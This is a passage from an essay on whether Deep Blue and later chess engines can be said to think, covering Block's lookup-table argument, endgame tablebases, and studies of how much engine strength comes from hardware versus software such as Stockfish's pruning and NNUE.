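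The computer scientist David Gelernter wrote in *Time* before the deciding game, when the match was tied, that the outcome hardly mattered and that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. Like Searle, he compared the machine to a calculator, and he concluded that chess, like arithmetic, does not take a mind. He denied that the machine had a mind because it did not want, fear or enjoy anything. He thought it conceivable that computers would one day do nearly everything better than people, and even write fluent poetry, but he was certain that they would still have no minds.

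### Did the critics move the standard?

AI researchers use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligent once a machine has it. Hofstadter described this habit in 1979 in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the rule that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

Dennett answered Deep Blue's critics ten years after the match. Bioethics Today's *Gary Kasparov and other protein machines* quotes him on the "caviling" of people who said that machines don't play chess the way humans do, or don't really play chess at all. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, he wrote that people dislike the idea that their own brains are machines made of protein, and he suspected that this motivated the critics. He may well be right about their motive, but their argument could still be good.

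People who believed that champion-level chess requires intelligence, but saw none in Deep Blue, had to give up one of those views. Giving up the belief about chess can be an honest response to evidence or a way to ensure that no machine ever counts as intelligent. Someone who changes their mind honestly should admit they were wrong, have a reason for denying that the machine is intelligent other than its being a machine, and keep to the new standard when a machine meets it.

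Hofstadter does well on all of these. In 1979 he said what a champion program would be able to do, and anyone could check that Deep Blue couldn't do it. He admitted his mistake after the machine had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match, fifteen months before it won the 1997 rematch. Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to the 1997 victory, which makes it look like an excuse. When computers began to write poetry, which Hofstadter had counted as a human ability, he said that his beliefs were collapsing.

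Several other critics did not change their standards. McCarthy made the same complaint in 1989 and 1997. Gelernter relied on an argument that the philosopher Paul Ziff had made almost four decades earlier, that a robot could no more mean what it said than a phonograph record could. The fault in Gelernter's position is that no behaviour could ever meet his standard. Kasparov did change his standard, but gave a good reason for only part of the change.

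Simon shifted his standard for intelligence in the machine's favour. In 1958 he, Newell and Shaw had wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons. In 1996 he admitted that he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking. Lanier thought that shifting the standard this way was more dangerous than raising it. He argued that when people imagine a computer is intelligent, they quietly leave whatever it can't do out of their idea of the activity. Chess between people includes bluffing and projecting confidence, which the talk about Deep Blue left out, and Lanier thought this was where Kasparov failed.

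It is harder to judge whether the public as a whole changed its standard. Wright reported in March 1996 that many people doubted Deep Blue was thinking, though nobody doubted its skill, and that AI researchers already accepted that small talk and common sense were harder for machines than chess. These doubts were in print well before Kasparov lost the rematch. The people who had called chess the height of intellect were also often not the ones who were unimpressed in 1997, so the public may seem to have changed its standard when different people were speaking.

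Doubts from 1989 or 1996 about whether chess needs intelligence may still have been a response to the success of chess programs. Programs had been beating strong players since the 1970s, so doubters could already see where things were heading. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), Drew McDermott recalls telling a class on artificial intelligence after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. A year later, he noted that now that he and others had been proved wrong, many people were rushing to say that Deep Blue was not intelligent and that its victory meant nothing for AI.

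Asked about the first match in 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. By calling the measure arbitrary before any machine had met it, he openly conceded that meeting it would not settle whether the machine was intelligent.

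## The view that thinking is made of unthinking steps

Three days after the match, *The New York Times* printed a short version of an article by McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale. He agreed with the critics that Deep Blue was not intelligent. He took breadth to be the essence of intelligence, and Deep Blue could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the critics' reason, which was that Deep Blue understood nothing and only searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves.

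The critics assumed that intelligent behaviour can only come from intelligent steps. McDermott replied that explaining intelligence by intelligent parts would explain nothing, because the intelligence of the parts would still need explaining. Any real explanation has to end in small pieces of behaviour that are not intelligent. Presumably the brain works this way too, since each of its billions of neurons carries out hundreds of tiny operations a second, none of them intelligent. If anybody ever builds a truly intelligent computer, its computations will look as blind as Deep Blue's.

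When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. He suspected that grandmasters don't search as Deep Blue does, but thought that whatever they do would look just as blind on a computer. For example, most of a grandmaster's skill might lie in comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. People would call this insight because the right position simply comes to mind, while a computer doing the same would visibly work through 10,000 comparisons. McDermott saw no reason to call only the grandmaster's results intelligent if the computer's were essentially the same.

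At the end of the article he calls Deep Blue "a 'little bit' intelligent" because it knew a great deal about a very narrow subject. He doesn't reconcile this with his earlier statement that it was not intelligent, but the two claims are consistent if intelligence comes in degrees and Deep Blue had too little to be called intelligent in the ordinary sense.

### Kasparov as a search engine

In MIT Technology Review in 2007, Dennett applied the same reasoning to Kasparov. Commentators had insisted that Deep Blue's search was entirely unlike the way Kasparov found his moves, but Dennett replied that this was "simply not so". As far as anyone knew, he argued, Kasparov's brain was also a parallel search device, with outstanding methods for not wasting time on unlikely lines. Kasparov had learned some of these methods from past games and others from coaches and books, while Deep Blue had received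 most of its methods from its designers. Both took calculated risks about what to ignore, often with the calculation done in advance. Dennett treated "insight" as he had treated intuition in 1997, as only a name for not knowing how the good moves came.

Dennett also writes that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain plays chess. If that is right, nobody knew whether the two methods were alike, so his "simply not so" is too strong. He falls back on the claim that nobody has ever described a non-computational way for a brain to play chess. That is a fair challenge to the critics, but a brain could compute without searching through lines of play.

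He also stretches the term "brute force". He asks, "What do neurons know about chess?" and concludes that any work they do must be brute force of one sort or another. In that sense, a brain also recognises a face by brute force, and the term no longer distinguishes a machine that examines 23 billion positions from a master who considers 44.

Simon's 1996 argument did not depend on assumptions about neurons. According to The Spokesman-Review, he found two ingredients in human thought, "a great capacity for recognition" and an ability to search selectively. He found both in Deep Blue, which that year recognised about 6,400 patterns when it scored a position. Deep Blue did far more search for each act of recognition than humans do, but Simon still counted the combination as thinking.

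The newspaper describes Deep Blue's selectivity as recognising and discarding useless moves, but that description better fits Bernstein's 1958 program. Deep Blue's designers distrusted that method, and the machine was selective mainly in which lines it searched more deeply. It therefore had Simon's second ingredient, though in a weaker form than a person who never considers most of the moves on the board.

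In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), the philosopher Tim van Gelder concluded that Deep Blue was thinking about its moves because it used rules of thumb. At one level, a computer blindly follows instructions, but at another, those instructions contain rules of thumb that steer it towards sensible moves. He added that no simple brute-force machine could play good chess, because the number of possible lines grows too fast. This underrates search, since Belle, which looked at every move and had much less chess knowledge than Deep Blue, was already playing at master strength in 1983.

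### Ever simpler agents

The idea behind these arguments is older than Deep Blue. Molière made fun of doctors who explained that a sleeping potion works through its "dormative virtue", which only renames the effect. *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?* (Sober, 1982) recalls the joke and the lesson that several philosophers and psychologists had drawn from it, that an explanation has to break an ability into more rudimentary ones. Imagining a little man in the head who looks at pictures doesn't explain how a person sees, because the little man's sight then needs explaining.

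Dennett described the procedure in *Brainstorms* (1978), in a passage he quotes in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the job among evaluators, rememberers, overseers and the like. Each is a homunculus, a little man with one task. The programmer then divides each homunculus into several less clever ones, and repeats this until the simplest only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can replace these, so no homunculus is left to explain.

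Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, built a general theory of the mind on the same plan in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In its *Prologue*, he describes small parts called agents, each of which does something simple "that needs no mind or thought at all". He writes that joining these agents "in certain very special ways" produces true intelligence, so he did not claim that any collection of them makes a mind. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Push Singh warns readers not to take the word "society" too literally, because agents, unlike people, are narrow specialists.

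By 2008 Dennett still thought the scheme basically right but had changed his mind about the bottom level. He had pictured neurons as clerks in a well-run office. He now thought they compete with one another for energy, raw materials and influence, whereas a circuit in a computer gets its power whatever it does. He suspected that this difference explains the common feeling that a computer could never care about anything. Kasparov's smallest working parts may therefore differ from Deep Blue's more than the 1978 essay suggested, but this does not make them intelligent, and Dennett still denied that individual neurons are conscious.

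### One move, taken apart

The scheme is easy to apply to the eleventh move of game 5 in the 1997 match, when Deep Blue pushed a pawn instead of castling. It is natural to say that the machine as a whole preferred the pawn move.

At a lower level of description, the program's preference for the pawn move over castling is a comparison of two numbers, −0.05 for the pawn move and −0.15 for castling. The program kept the larger number, which is the job Dennett gave his least intelligent homunculi.

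Minimax produced each of the two scores by passing values up a tree of positions. The procedure is not specific to chess, so with different rules and a different way of scoring positions, it would play checkers. The chess knowledge is in the move generator, which encodes the rules, and the evaluation function, which encodes a view of what makes a position good.

If a position at the end of the tree has a black rook on a file with no pawns, the chip's pawn detectors select an entry from its small table, and another circuit adds that entry to the position's score. With the invented values used earlier, the entry is a quarter of a pawn. The adding circuit does nothing specific to chess and would work the same way in a cash register.

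Deep Blue's smallest parts contain no chess knowledge, yet no single step in breaking the machine down into those parts removes it. Suppose an engineer swapped two entries in the table of values, so that a rook stuck behind its own pawn earned a quarter of a pawn and a rook on an open file earned nothing. Every circuit would work as well as before, but Deep Blue would play worse chess. The knowledge about rooks lies in the link between a detector and a number, so testing the parts one at a time would never reveal it.

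A critic could rightly say that the knowledge in the rook table belonged to the people who chose those numbers, but the same is not true of the move. No table contained the judgement that, in this position, the pawn move was better than castling. The program reached it after about three minutes of search, and nobody on the team knew it beforehand. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes the general point that a game program can find a forced win its programmer could never have seen, so the discovery cannot simply be something the programmer already believed.

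### A machine that answers from a list

These arguments answer the charge of blindness, but they don't show that Deep Blue thinks. A telephone directory consists of letters, as every novel does, but it isn't a novel. Similarly, even if every intelligent thing has unintelligent parts, it doesn't follow that everything with unintelligent parts that succeeds at a hard task is intelligent.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example of success without intelligence. He imagined a machine that has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a very large team could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. The machine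 would seem as sensible as a person. Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to the people who wrote the list.

He also used a chess example, which he had heard was a true story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. The two games are identical, so Jones either draws both or wins one and loses the other. He is certain to score one point out of two without knowing any chess strategy.

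Block accepts that a machine designed by people could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed. His own machine is not intelligent, he argues, because somebody thought of each reply in advance. He qualifies this in a footnote, where he says the machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced its list of replies, because its processing is of the most elementary kind. He wished he could say more about the "richness" it lacks, but thought he did not need to, since a person can refute a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

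Deep Blue was close to Block's machine when playing from its hand-made opening book, since Benjamin or another grandmaster had thought of those moves. But human masters memorise openings too. Dennett makes this point using a variant of chess, proposed by Bobby Fischer, in which the starting positions of the pieces are chosen at random. Memorised openings would be almost useless in it, and Dennett thought it far from clear whether people or machines would suffer more.

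### A real table

The endgame tablebase is a working counterpart in chess to Block's list. Programmers build one backwards from every checkmate possible with a given set of pieces. They mark the positions from which one move produces checkmate, then the positions in which every move by the defender leads to a marked position, and repeat the two steps until they find no new positions to mark. The positions still unmarked are draws. A program that uses the finished table looks up the position after each of its legal moves and plays a move with the best result.

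A table is more practical for chess than for conversation because the right move depends almost entirely on the current position rather than on how the players reached it. A table of replies to every possible 40-move game would need about 30^40, or 10^59, entries if the opponent had 30 choices at each move. A table of positions would need about 10^43, by Shannon's estimate. Block estimated about 10^1500 conversations for his own machine. McDermott allowed longer remarks and calculated about 10^367 possible inputs at each turn, or about 10^18,000 over 50 exchanges (his paper gives a slightly lower figure).

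According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for all positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. In February 2026, the free chess site Lichess put part of the eight-piece set online. Lichess' *Op1* covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can reach the far end without a capture. These are only 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions, about 5 × 10^14, but roughly half of the eight-piece endings in real games, because a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and usually at least one survives. The tables take up 63 TiB, about 69 trillion bytes. Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece table soon.

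Within their range, the tables are better than any player. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that one bishop move on move 66 would have saved Black in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. The new table gives the answer instantly. Rocky64, in *Eight-piece tablebases*, reports a seven-piece position in which the winning side needs 517 moves to force a decisive capture or mate, and an eight-piece position that needs 400. He writes that the solution to the eight-piece position "defies human understanding".

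People don't generally credit a tablebase with thinking. It stores an answer for every position it covers, like Block's list, except that no person thought of the answers. As McDermott pointed out, a chess master can follow the log of a Deep Blue search because it consists of lines of play and scores. A tablebase gives the master only a result and a distance, such as the number of moves to mate.

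Modern engines do not owe much of their strength to tablebases, either. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (syzygy, 2026), a user posted the result of 50,000 very fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could look up any position with up to six pieces in a tablebase. That copy finished about 1 rating point ahead, which is within the margin of error. Ordinary search already handles most of what the six-piece tables contain.

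### Ruling out the table

A defender of Deep Blue therefore needs a condition that the machine meets and a tablebase doesn't. Depending on search cannot be that condition, because a tablebase also depends on search, done before the game instead of during it. In the same *Tablebase suggestion* thread, the engine author H. G. Muller described a tablebase as "the result of an infinitely deep search".

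McDermott would rather accept that a lookup table could be intelligent than look for a condition that rules it out. Programmers routinely speed up a program by rewriting it, for instance by replacing a loop that runs three times with three copies of its contents. He imagines a program that models a person well enough to converse for an hour, and shows that this kind of mechanical rewriting could turn it into a table that gives exactly the same replies. If the original program was intelligent, he can find no plausible point at which the rewriting made it stop being intelligent, so he concludes that nobody can dismiss Block's machine out of hand.

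The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence that nothing changes. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, though losing no single strand made him so. In the chess case, the rewriting fairly clearly removes the work done during the game, because all of it is finished beforehand. If any of that work deserved to be called thinking, it was the building of the table, and even that involved no judgement about which positions were promising, because the builders wanted all of them.

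Block credits Dennett with pressing another answer at a conference in 1978. Allen Newell and Simon had said that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Dennett proposed adding this to the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without such an explosion. Block replied that if "averting" the explosion means avoiding it altogether, people may not qualify, since human minds may only put it off for long enough to cope. If it means putting it off, a cleverly compressed version of his table might qualify too.

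Deep Blue only postponed the combinatorial explosion. Even with perfect pruning, searching two more ply multiplies the work by 35. A tablebase postpones the explosion much less successfully. The number of legal positions grows about ninetyfold between seven pieces and eight, and Shannon's full dictionary would be about 2 × 10^28 times the size of the new Lichess set. For the whole game of chess, Dennett's condition separates Deep Blue from the complete table, because Deep Blue existed and the table cannot. This did not trouble Block, who was testing a definition and needed only a logically possible machine. His objection has much less force against someone judging chess players that actually exist.

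Block also objected that the added condition was ad hoc and would count other unintelligent machines as intelligent, such as one that imitated a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. But he admitted that he had only sketched this case. The condition isn't ad hoc, because Newell and Simon had not devised it to deal with Block's machine. They thought the purpose of intelligence was to cope with too many possibilities.

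McDermott reports a related proposal by Dowe and Hájek, who would require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. This also favours Deep Blue. Its roughly 8,000 patterns apply to any position that can arise, while the Lichess files use about one bit for every position they cover. The condition has to limit time as well as size, because the program that builds a tablebase is short. It needs little more than the rules of chess, and with unlimited time it could solve the whole game.

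Simon's two ingredients, recognition and search, give a similar result more simply. A tablebase uses only recognition, and a program that tried moves without scoring them would use only search. Deep Blue combined the two, and each made up for the other's faults. By the same test, McDermott's grandmaster with 10,000 stored positions is more than a lookup machine. The position on the board is almost never one of the 10,000, so the grandmaster has to find the relevant one and work out what the difference means.

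Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects looking inside the conversation machine and argues that its linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence. This argument seems hard to apply to chess, where a tablebase makes no mistakes. A tablebase does treat all drawing moves as equal, even if some are harder for the opponent to answer, but Deep Blue's minimax rule also ignored the opponent's weaknesses.

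### Wings that do not flap

McDermott summed up his case by comparing the claim that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess to the claim that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to support the opposite conclusion, and it is consistent with either view.

The comparison with airplanes fully answers the objection that Deep Blue plays differently from people, which is no better than objecting that airplanes don't flap their wings. It does not answer the objection that Deep Blue wasn't doing the same kind of thing as people, because flying takes more than getting through the air. A stone thrown over a wall and a passenger asleep on a plane both get through the air, but neither flies the way a swallow does. Jones, who relays moves between two grandmasters, is like the passenger because someone else works out the moves he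 plays.

Aeroplanes count as flying partly because they stay up as a gliding bird does, on the lift from their wings. The best candidate for a similar likeness between Deep Blue and Kasparov is the one Simon named, recognition that guides a selective search. Supporting this would take evidence about how masters find their moves, which neither McDermott's argument nor Dennett's provides.

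## How much of the strength came from computing power

Critics and defenders of Deep Blue mostly assumed that engines play well because they calculate so much. But "brute force" is a fair description only if most of the improvement in engines since the 1950s came from faster computers rather than better programs.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure this. They collected ratings and speeds for programs from Bernstein's of 1957 to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 world computer championship, and measured computing power as the number of positions a program examined per second. Over those years it grew about a hundred-million-fold, or 38 percent a year. They then fitted a straight line to 31 data points:

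rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

On the fitted line, a program's rating is 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions searched per second), so each tenfold increase in speed goes with a gain of 242 points. For Belle, which searched 160,000 positions a second, the line gives about 2340. Belle earned the American master's title, which starts at 2200, so the fit is reasonable given that the line typically misses by 180 points. By the formula for expected scores, a 242-point advantage gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−242/400)), or 0.80, so a program ten times as fast should take about 80 points from 100 games against the slower one.

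Differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. That left 12 percent for everything else, including better software.

### Two things that rose together

A regression like this can't separate the effects of two causes that grow together, so the 88 percent can't be read as hardware's share of the improvement. At 38 percent a year, computing power rises tenfold in about seven years. Suppose that in each such period faster machines added 140 points and new programming ideas added 100. The fitted line would show a gain of 240 points for every tenfold increase in speed, and speed would statistically explain nearly all the variation, even though programming ideas had produced more than 40 percent of the gain.

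Thompson and colleagues knew of the problem and answered it with two arguments. Engineers in the fields they studied had shown by experiment that more computing improves results, and the owners of these systems would hardly have spent so much on hardware otherwise. Both arguments support the claim that speed helps, which nobody disputes, but neither is evidence of how much of the 242 points came from speed alone. They also conceded that the first argument may be weaker for chess after 1997, when the machines became cheaper and engineers had less reason to prove that extra computing improved results. In their conclusion, they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it", a broader claim than the 88 percent suggests.

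Their own check on the problem compared changes in speed and rating instead of levels, and it gave a much lower estimate of 93 points per tenfold increase in speed. The standard error was 55, so the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 200. Changes in speed explained 3 percent of the variation in rating changes. They called this a harsher test, since programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. It is also very noisy, with a typical error of over 1,700 points, about half the distance from a novice to the best engine.

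The ratings combine two scales. Those up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones come from championships in which only programs played. The 665-point gap between Stockfish 13's rating of 3547 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, is therefore not a measured difference.

### New programs on old computers

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software by holding one fixed and changing the other. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two such tests and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result. One would measure how little computing power a new engine needs to match an old one running on old hardware. The other would measure how much an old engine needs to match a new one running on modern hardware. Christiano expected the results to differ because programmers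 partly adapt their software to the machines of the day, and that work helps little on slower machines.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated older computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a hand-written evaluation function, could search. The engine's rating fell to about 2850, Kasparov's rating in 1997, at a speed that Hippke matched to a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer chip from 1994. By this estimate, a desktop computer with the right program could have played at Kasparov's level three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him.

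A year later Hippke repeated the work with the details published, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish played a copy of itself that had half the time, then the half-time version played one with a quarter, and so on down. Each of these rows allows one sixteenth of the positions in the row above:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
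|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

The line Thompson and colleagues fitted would predict a loss of 291 points at every step. With the program held fixed, the loss is several times larger on a very slow machine and about a third as large on a fast one.

This time Hippke estimated that newer software could have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1997, rather than 1994. Hippke also noted that the PC programs of the day reached that level only around 2006, so better software accounts for the gap of about ten years.

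The year is the least certain part of the result. Hippke allowed for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to dates before 2000, and the published speeds fit the date poorly. For example, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. In three minutes it would search 1.1 million positions, which corresponds to a rating of 3205 in the table, far above Kasparov's. Hippke also did not reduce the memory to what an old machine would have had, which may have made the slowed program look stronger, and had to assume that 2850 on a list of engines means the same as 2850 among people. The matches of Stockfish against itself probably exaggerated the losses, which would make the slowed program look weaker than it was.

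The comparison with Deep Blue holds despite these doubts. According to the table, Stockfish 8 reached 2850 with roughly 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue searched about 23 billion in three minutes, nearly 300,000 times as many. Even if the rating were off by 200 points, Stockfish would still need to search only a tiny fraction as many positions as Deep Blue did.

### Old programs on new computers

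In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke tested how much extra computing power Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. It needed 32 times as much. Good home processors ran Stockfish at 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, so hardware had become about eight times faster. Over those eight years, software improvements were therefore worth five doublings of computing power, while faster hardware provided about three.

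Hippke also compared the effects of hardware and software in rating points. Eight times the computing power raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions is 379 points on a list where they play many different engines, and 631 when Stockfish versions play only one another, which exaggerates the differences. Faster hardware therefore accounted for between 30 and 50 percent of the gain, and software for the rest. All the games were fast, with 30 seconds or less for each player, and Hippke assumed without testing that slower games would give the same result.

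Software accounts for a larger share of the improvement when the comparison goes further back. Rebel 6, a leading program of 1994, lost all of its first 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish on modern hardware. Hippke then ran 1,911 more games against Stockfish 13, and Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it about 940 rating points behind. Running on a modern computer, some 200 times faster than the one it was written for, had raised Rebel's rating by only about 270 points, so about three quarters of the improvement between 1994 and 2020 came from software. These fractions are rough because the calculation combines ratings from two lists with different opponents. But Stockfish was clearly much stronger, and when Hippke limited its search, it matched Rebel while examining 1/800 as many positions.

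An earlier survey, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), gave hardware more credit. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and judged the very noisy evidence consistent with hardware supplying about half of that gain. One natural experiment came in 2008, when the Swedish association that rates chess computers moved its programs to machines with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores. Their ratings rose by 120 points on average. The fitted line would have predicted nearly 220 for eight times the computing power, though programs cannot use extra cores at full efficiency. Grace also doubted an older estimate that credited hardware with all the progress between 1978 and 1989, because it implied that a decade of programming had contributed nothing.

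The shares differ because they depend on the period and on how fast the computers were to begin with. When machines searched a few thousand positions per move, better programming could hardly match the gains from extra speed. Belle's designers were working near that speed when they got over 200 points from each extra ply. At millions of positions per move, doubling the speed again adds very little, and most further gains have to come from the program.

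### Nine moves in ten

Stockfish's main advantage over earlier engines is that it ignores most of the tree. Perfect alpha-beta pruning leaves the equivalent of about 6 of the roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. According to Stockfish's developers, version 15.1 reduces this to about 1.5 in deep searches. At that rate, a search to a nominal depth of 50 ply examines 1.5^50, or about 640 million, positions, while perfect alpha-beta pruning would need about 10^39.

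Chess programs decide which positions to stop searching with rules that can be wrong. One of the oldest is null-move pruning. When a position already looks very good for the side to move, the program lets that side pass, which is illegal in chess, and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still has a score above the limit at which the opponent would avoid the position, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the program drops the position. The rule depends on the fact that having the move is nearly always an advantage. It fails in *zugzwang*, where any move does harm. Zugzwang is common in endings, so programs switch the rule off when few pieces remain.

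Late-move reductions rely on good move ordering. The program searches the first few moves in its list to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the late moves scores better than expected, the program searches it again to full depth. Other rules skip late moves entirely when little depth remains. Extensions do the opposite, following lines such as checks beyond the nominal depth.

Stockfish uses selective search, which Shannon favoured and the Northwestern programmers abandoned in 1973. The method works now because the engine can reconsider moves it has rejected. Bernstein's program discarded moves permanently, whereas Stockfish usually rejects a move after a shallow search of its consequences and looks at it again in later rounds as the depth increases. The developers admit that it still sometimes overlooks a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth.

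Modern programmers can also find out which rules are worth the computing time they take. They test each change on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, usually by playing tens of thousands of fast games between the old version and the new, which nobody could have done in the 1960s.

### A network small enough to search with

Until 2020 Stockfish scored positions with a formula, much longer than Shannon's, that experts had written and Fishtest had tuned. Its replacement, NNUE, is an "efficiently updatable" neural network, an idea that came from programs for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network's inputs are little more than which piece stands on which square. Programmers train it on the scores that a moderately deep search gives to millions of positions, so it learns to estimate the score such a search would give without running it.

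Neural networks are normally far too slow for a program that scores millions of positions a second. NNUE is fast enough because a typical move changes only two or three of its inputs. Each input has its own list of numbers, and the network's first and largest layer adds up the lists for all the pieces on the board. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the list for its old square and adds the list for its new one. It recalculates only the small remaining layers in full, and the whole evaluation takes less than a millionth of a second on an ordinary processor.

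In the developers' tests, the network gained 93 Elo points over the old formula in 60,000 games at ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and 89 points in 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Estimates for the finished Stockfish 12, which included other changes, were higher. Doggers puts the gain at 130 points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, measured 116 points over 500 games, according to the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020).

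Kaufman also noticed that the new version searched only about 76 percent as many positions a second as the old one. According to the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, that loss of speed should have lowered its rating by about 30 points. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the engine ran at half its previous speed, at over 50 million positions a second. The engine played better while examining fewer positions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wins through the sheer number of positions it searches.

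The developers deleted the hand-written formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Lichess. Stockfish 19, the current release, came out on 5 September 2026. According to Stockfish (2026), it is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which means an expected score of 56 percent. It wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses, where a pair is the same opening played once with each colour. Its network learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, an engine with a much larger network.

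A gain of 44 points is smaller than it would have been 30 years ago, partly because the best engines now draw nearly all their games against one another from balanced openings. Testers have to start from lopsided positions to see any difference between them. Ratings count wins and draws, so if chess is a draw with best play, more speed or cleverness could not add many points. This ceiling, rather than any weakness in the machine, may explain some of the flattening in Hippke's table.

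### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more and more computing power, chiefly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess was an early example. Programs that relied on massive search beat those that researchers had tried to give a human understanding of the game.

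Hippke took the essay to mean that computing power matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two or less. That version of the claim is false for chess. Eight years of work on Stockfish improved it as much as a 32-fold increase in computing power would have, and the improvement from Rebel to Stockfish 13 was equivalent to an 800-fold increase.

Sutton's claim about human knowledge is better supported. Programs that relied on goals and plausible-move rules lost to full-width search in the 1970s, and a network trained on search results replaced the experts' formula a year after the essay appeared. But for 23 years after Deep Blue, the strongest conventional engines still relied on concepts that people had written down, and they improved enormously in that time. Null-move pruning is also human knowledge, a single general fact about chess that is extremely useful in search.

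Developing better software also took a great deal of computing power. A test of 60,000 games at about half a minute each would keep one processor core busy for three weeks, and the developers run such tests constantly. A modern engine running on a 1994 computer still benefits from all of that earlier computing. Christiano wanted to exclude anything that designers of the old engine lacked the computing power to produce, or at least to measure its influence, but Hippke's experiments neither exclude the tuning nor measure its influence. A commenter on Christiano's proposal made a stronger objection, that networks improved play mainly because new hardware had made them practical to train. The split between hardware and software therefore separates computing during the game from everything else, which includes both human ideas and earlier machine time in proportions nobody has measured.

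### Where the label fits

"Brute force" describes Belle almost perfectly, since it searched every move, scored positions crudely and played better with each increase in speed. The term fits Deep Blue less well, because Deep Blue searched some lines more deeply than others and used thousands of patterns to evaluate positions.

Stockfish 8's strength is harder to attribute to computing power. On a fast computer it searched many millions of positions per move, but it relied on a large set of carefully tested rules for deciding what to leave out of the search. Even with nearly all of that speed removed, it could still play at about Kasparov's level. Stockfish's developers estimated, without running the match, that version 11 could hold its own against the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or less than a fifth of a second for every three minutes. Version 11 was the last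 before Stockfish began using a neural network in 2020, which made its scoring of positions more complex too.

The term "brute force" still fits chess engines only in the number of positions they search. Stockfish 8 needed 80,000 positions to match Kasparov, which is few for a machine but far more than the 44 that de Groot's master considered.

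## How human masters choose moves, and how engines differ

In a 2007 MIT Technology Review essay, Dennett wrote that there was "not yet any evidence at all" that Kasparov found his moves by means very unlike Deep Blue's. He granted that their search trees "no doubt differed dramatically" in shape, but denied that this made Kasparov's way of choosing a move entirely different. By then, psychologists had been studying for sixty years how chess players choose moves. Their experiments can show how much the search differs and whether masters rely heavily on something other than search.

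### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study published in 1946, De Groot asked players to choose a move in an unfamiliar position as they would in a tournament. His grandmasters, some of whom were among the best players in the world, seldom considered more than 100 positions before deciding.

Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, compared de Groot's figures for one position with figures from 48 Swiss players who analysed it in 1986. He graded the chosen moves from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one. Average depth is the mean length, in ply, of the lines a player followed.

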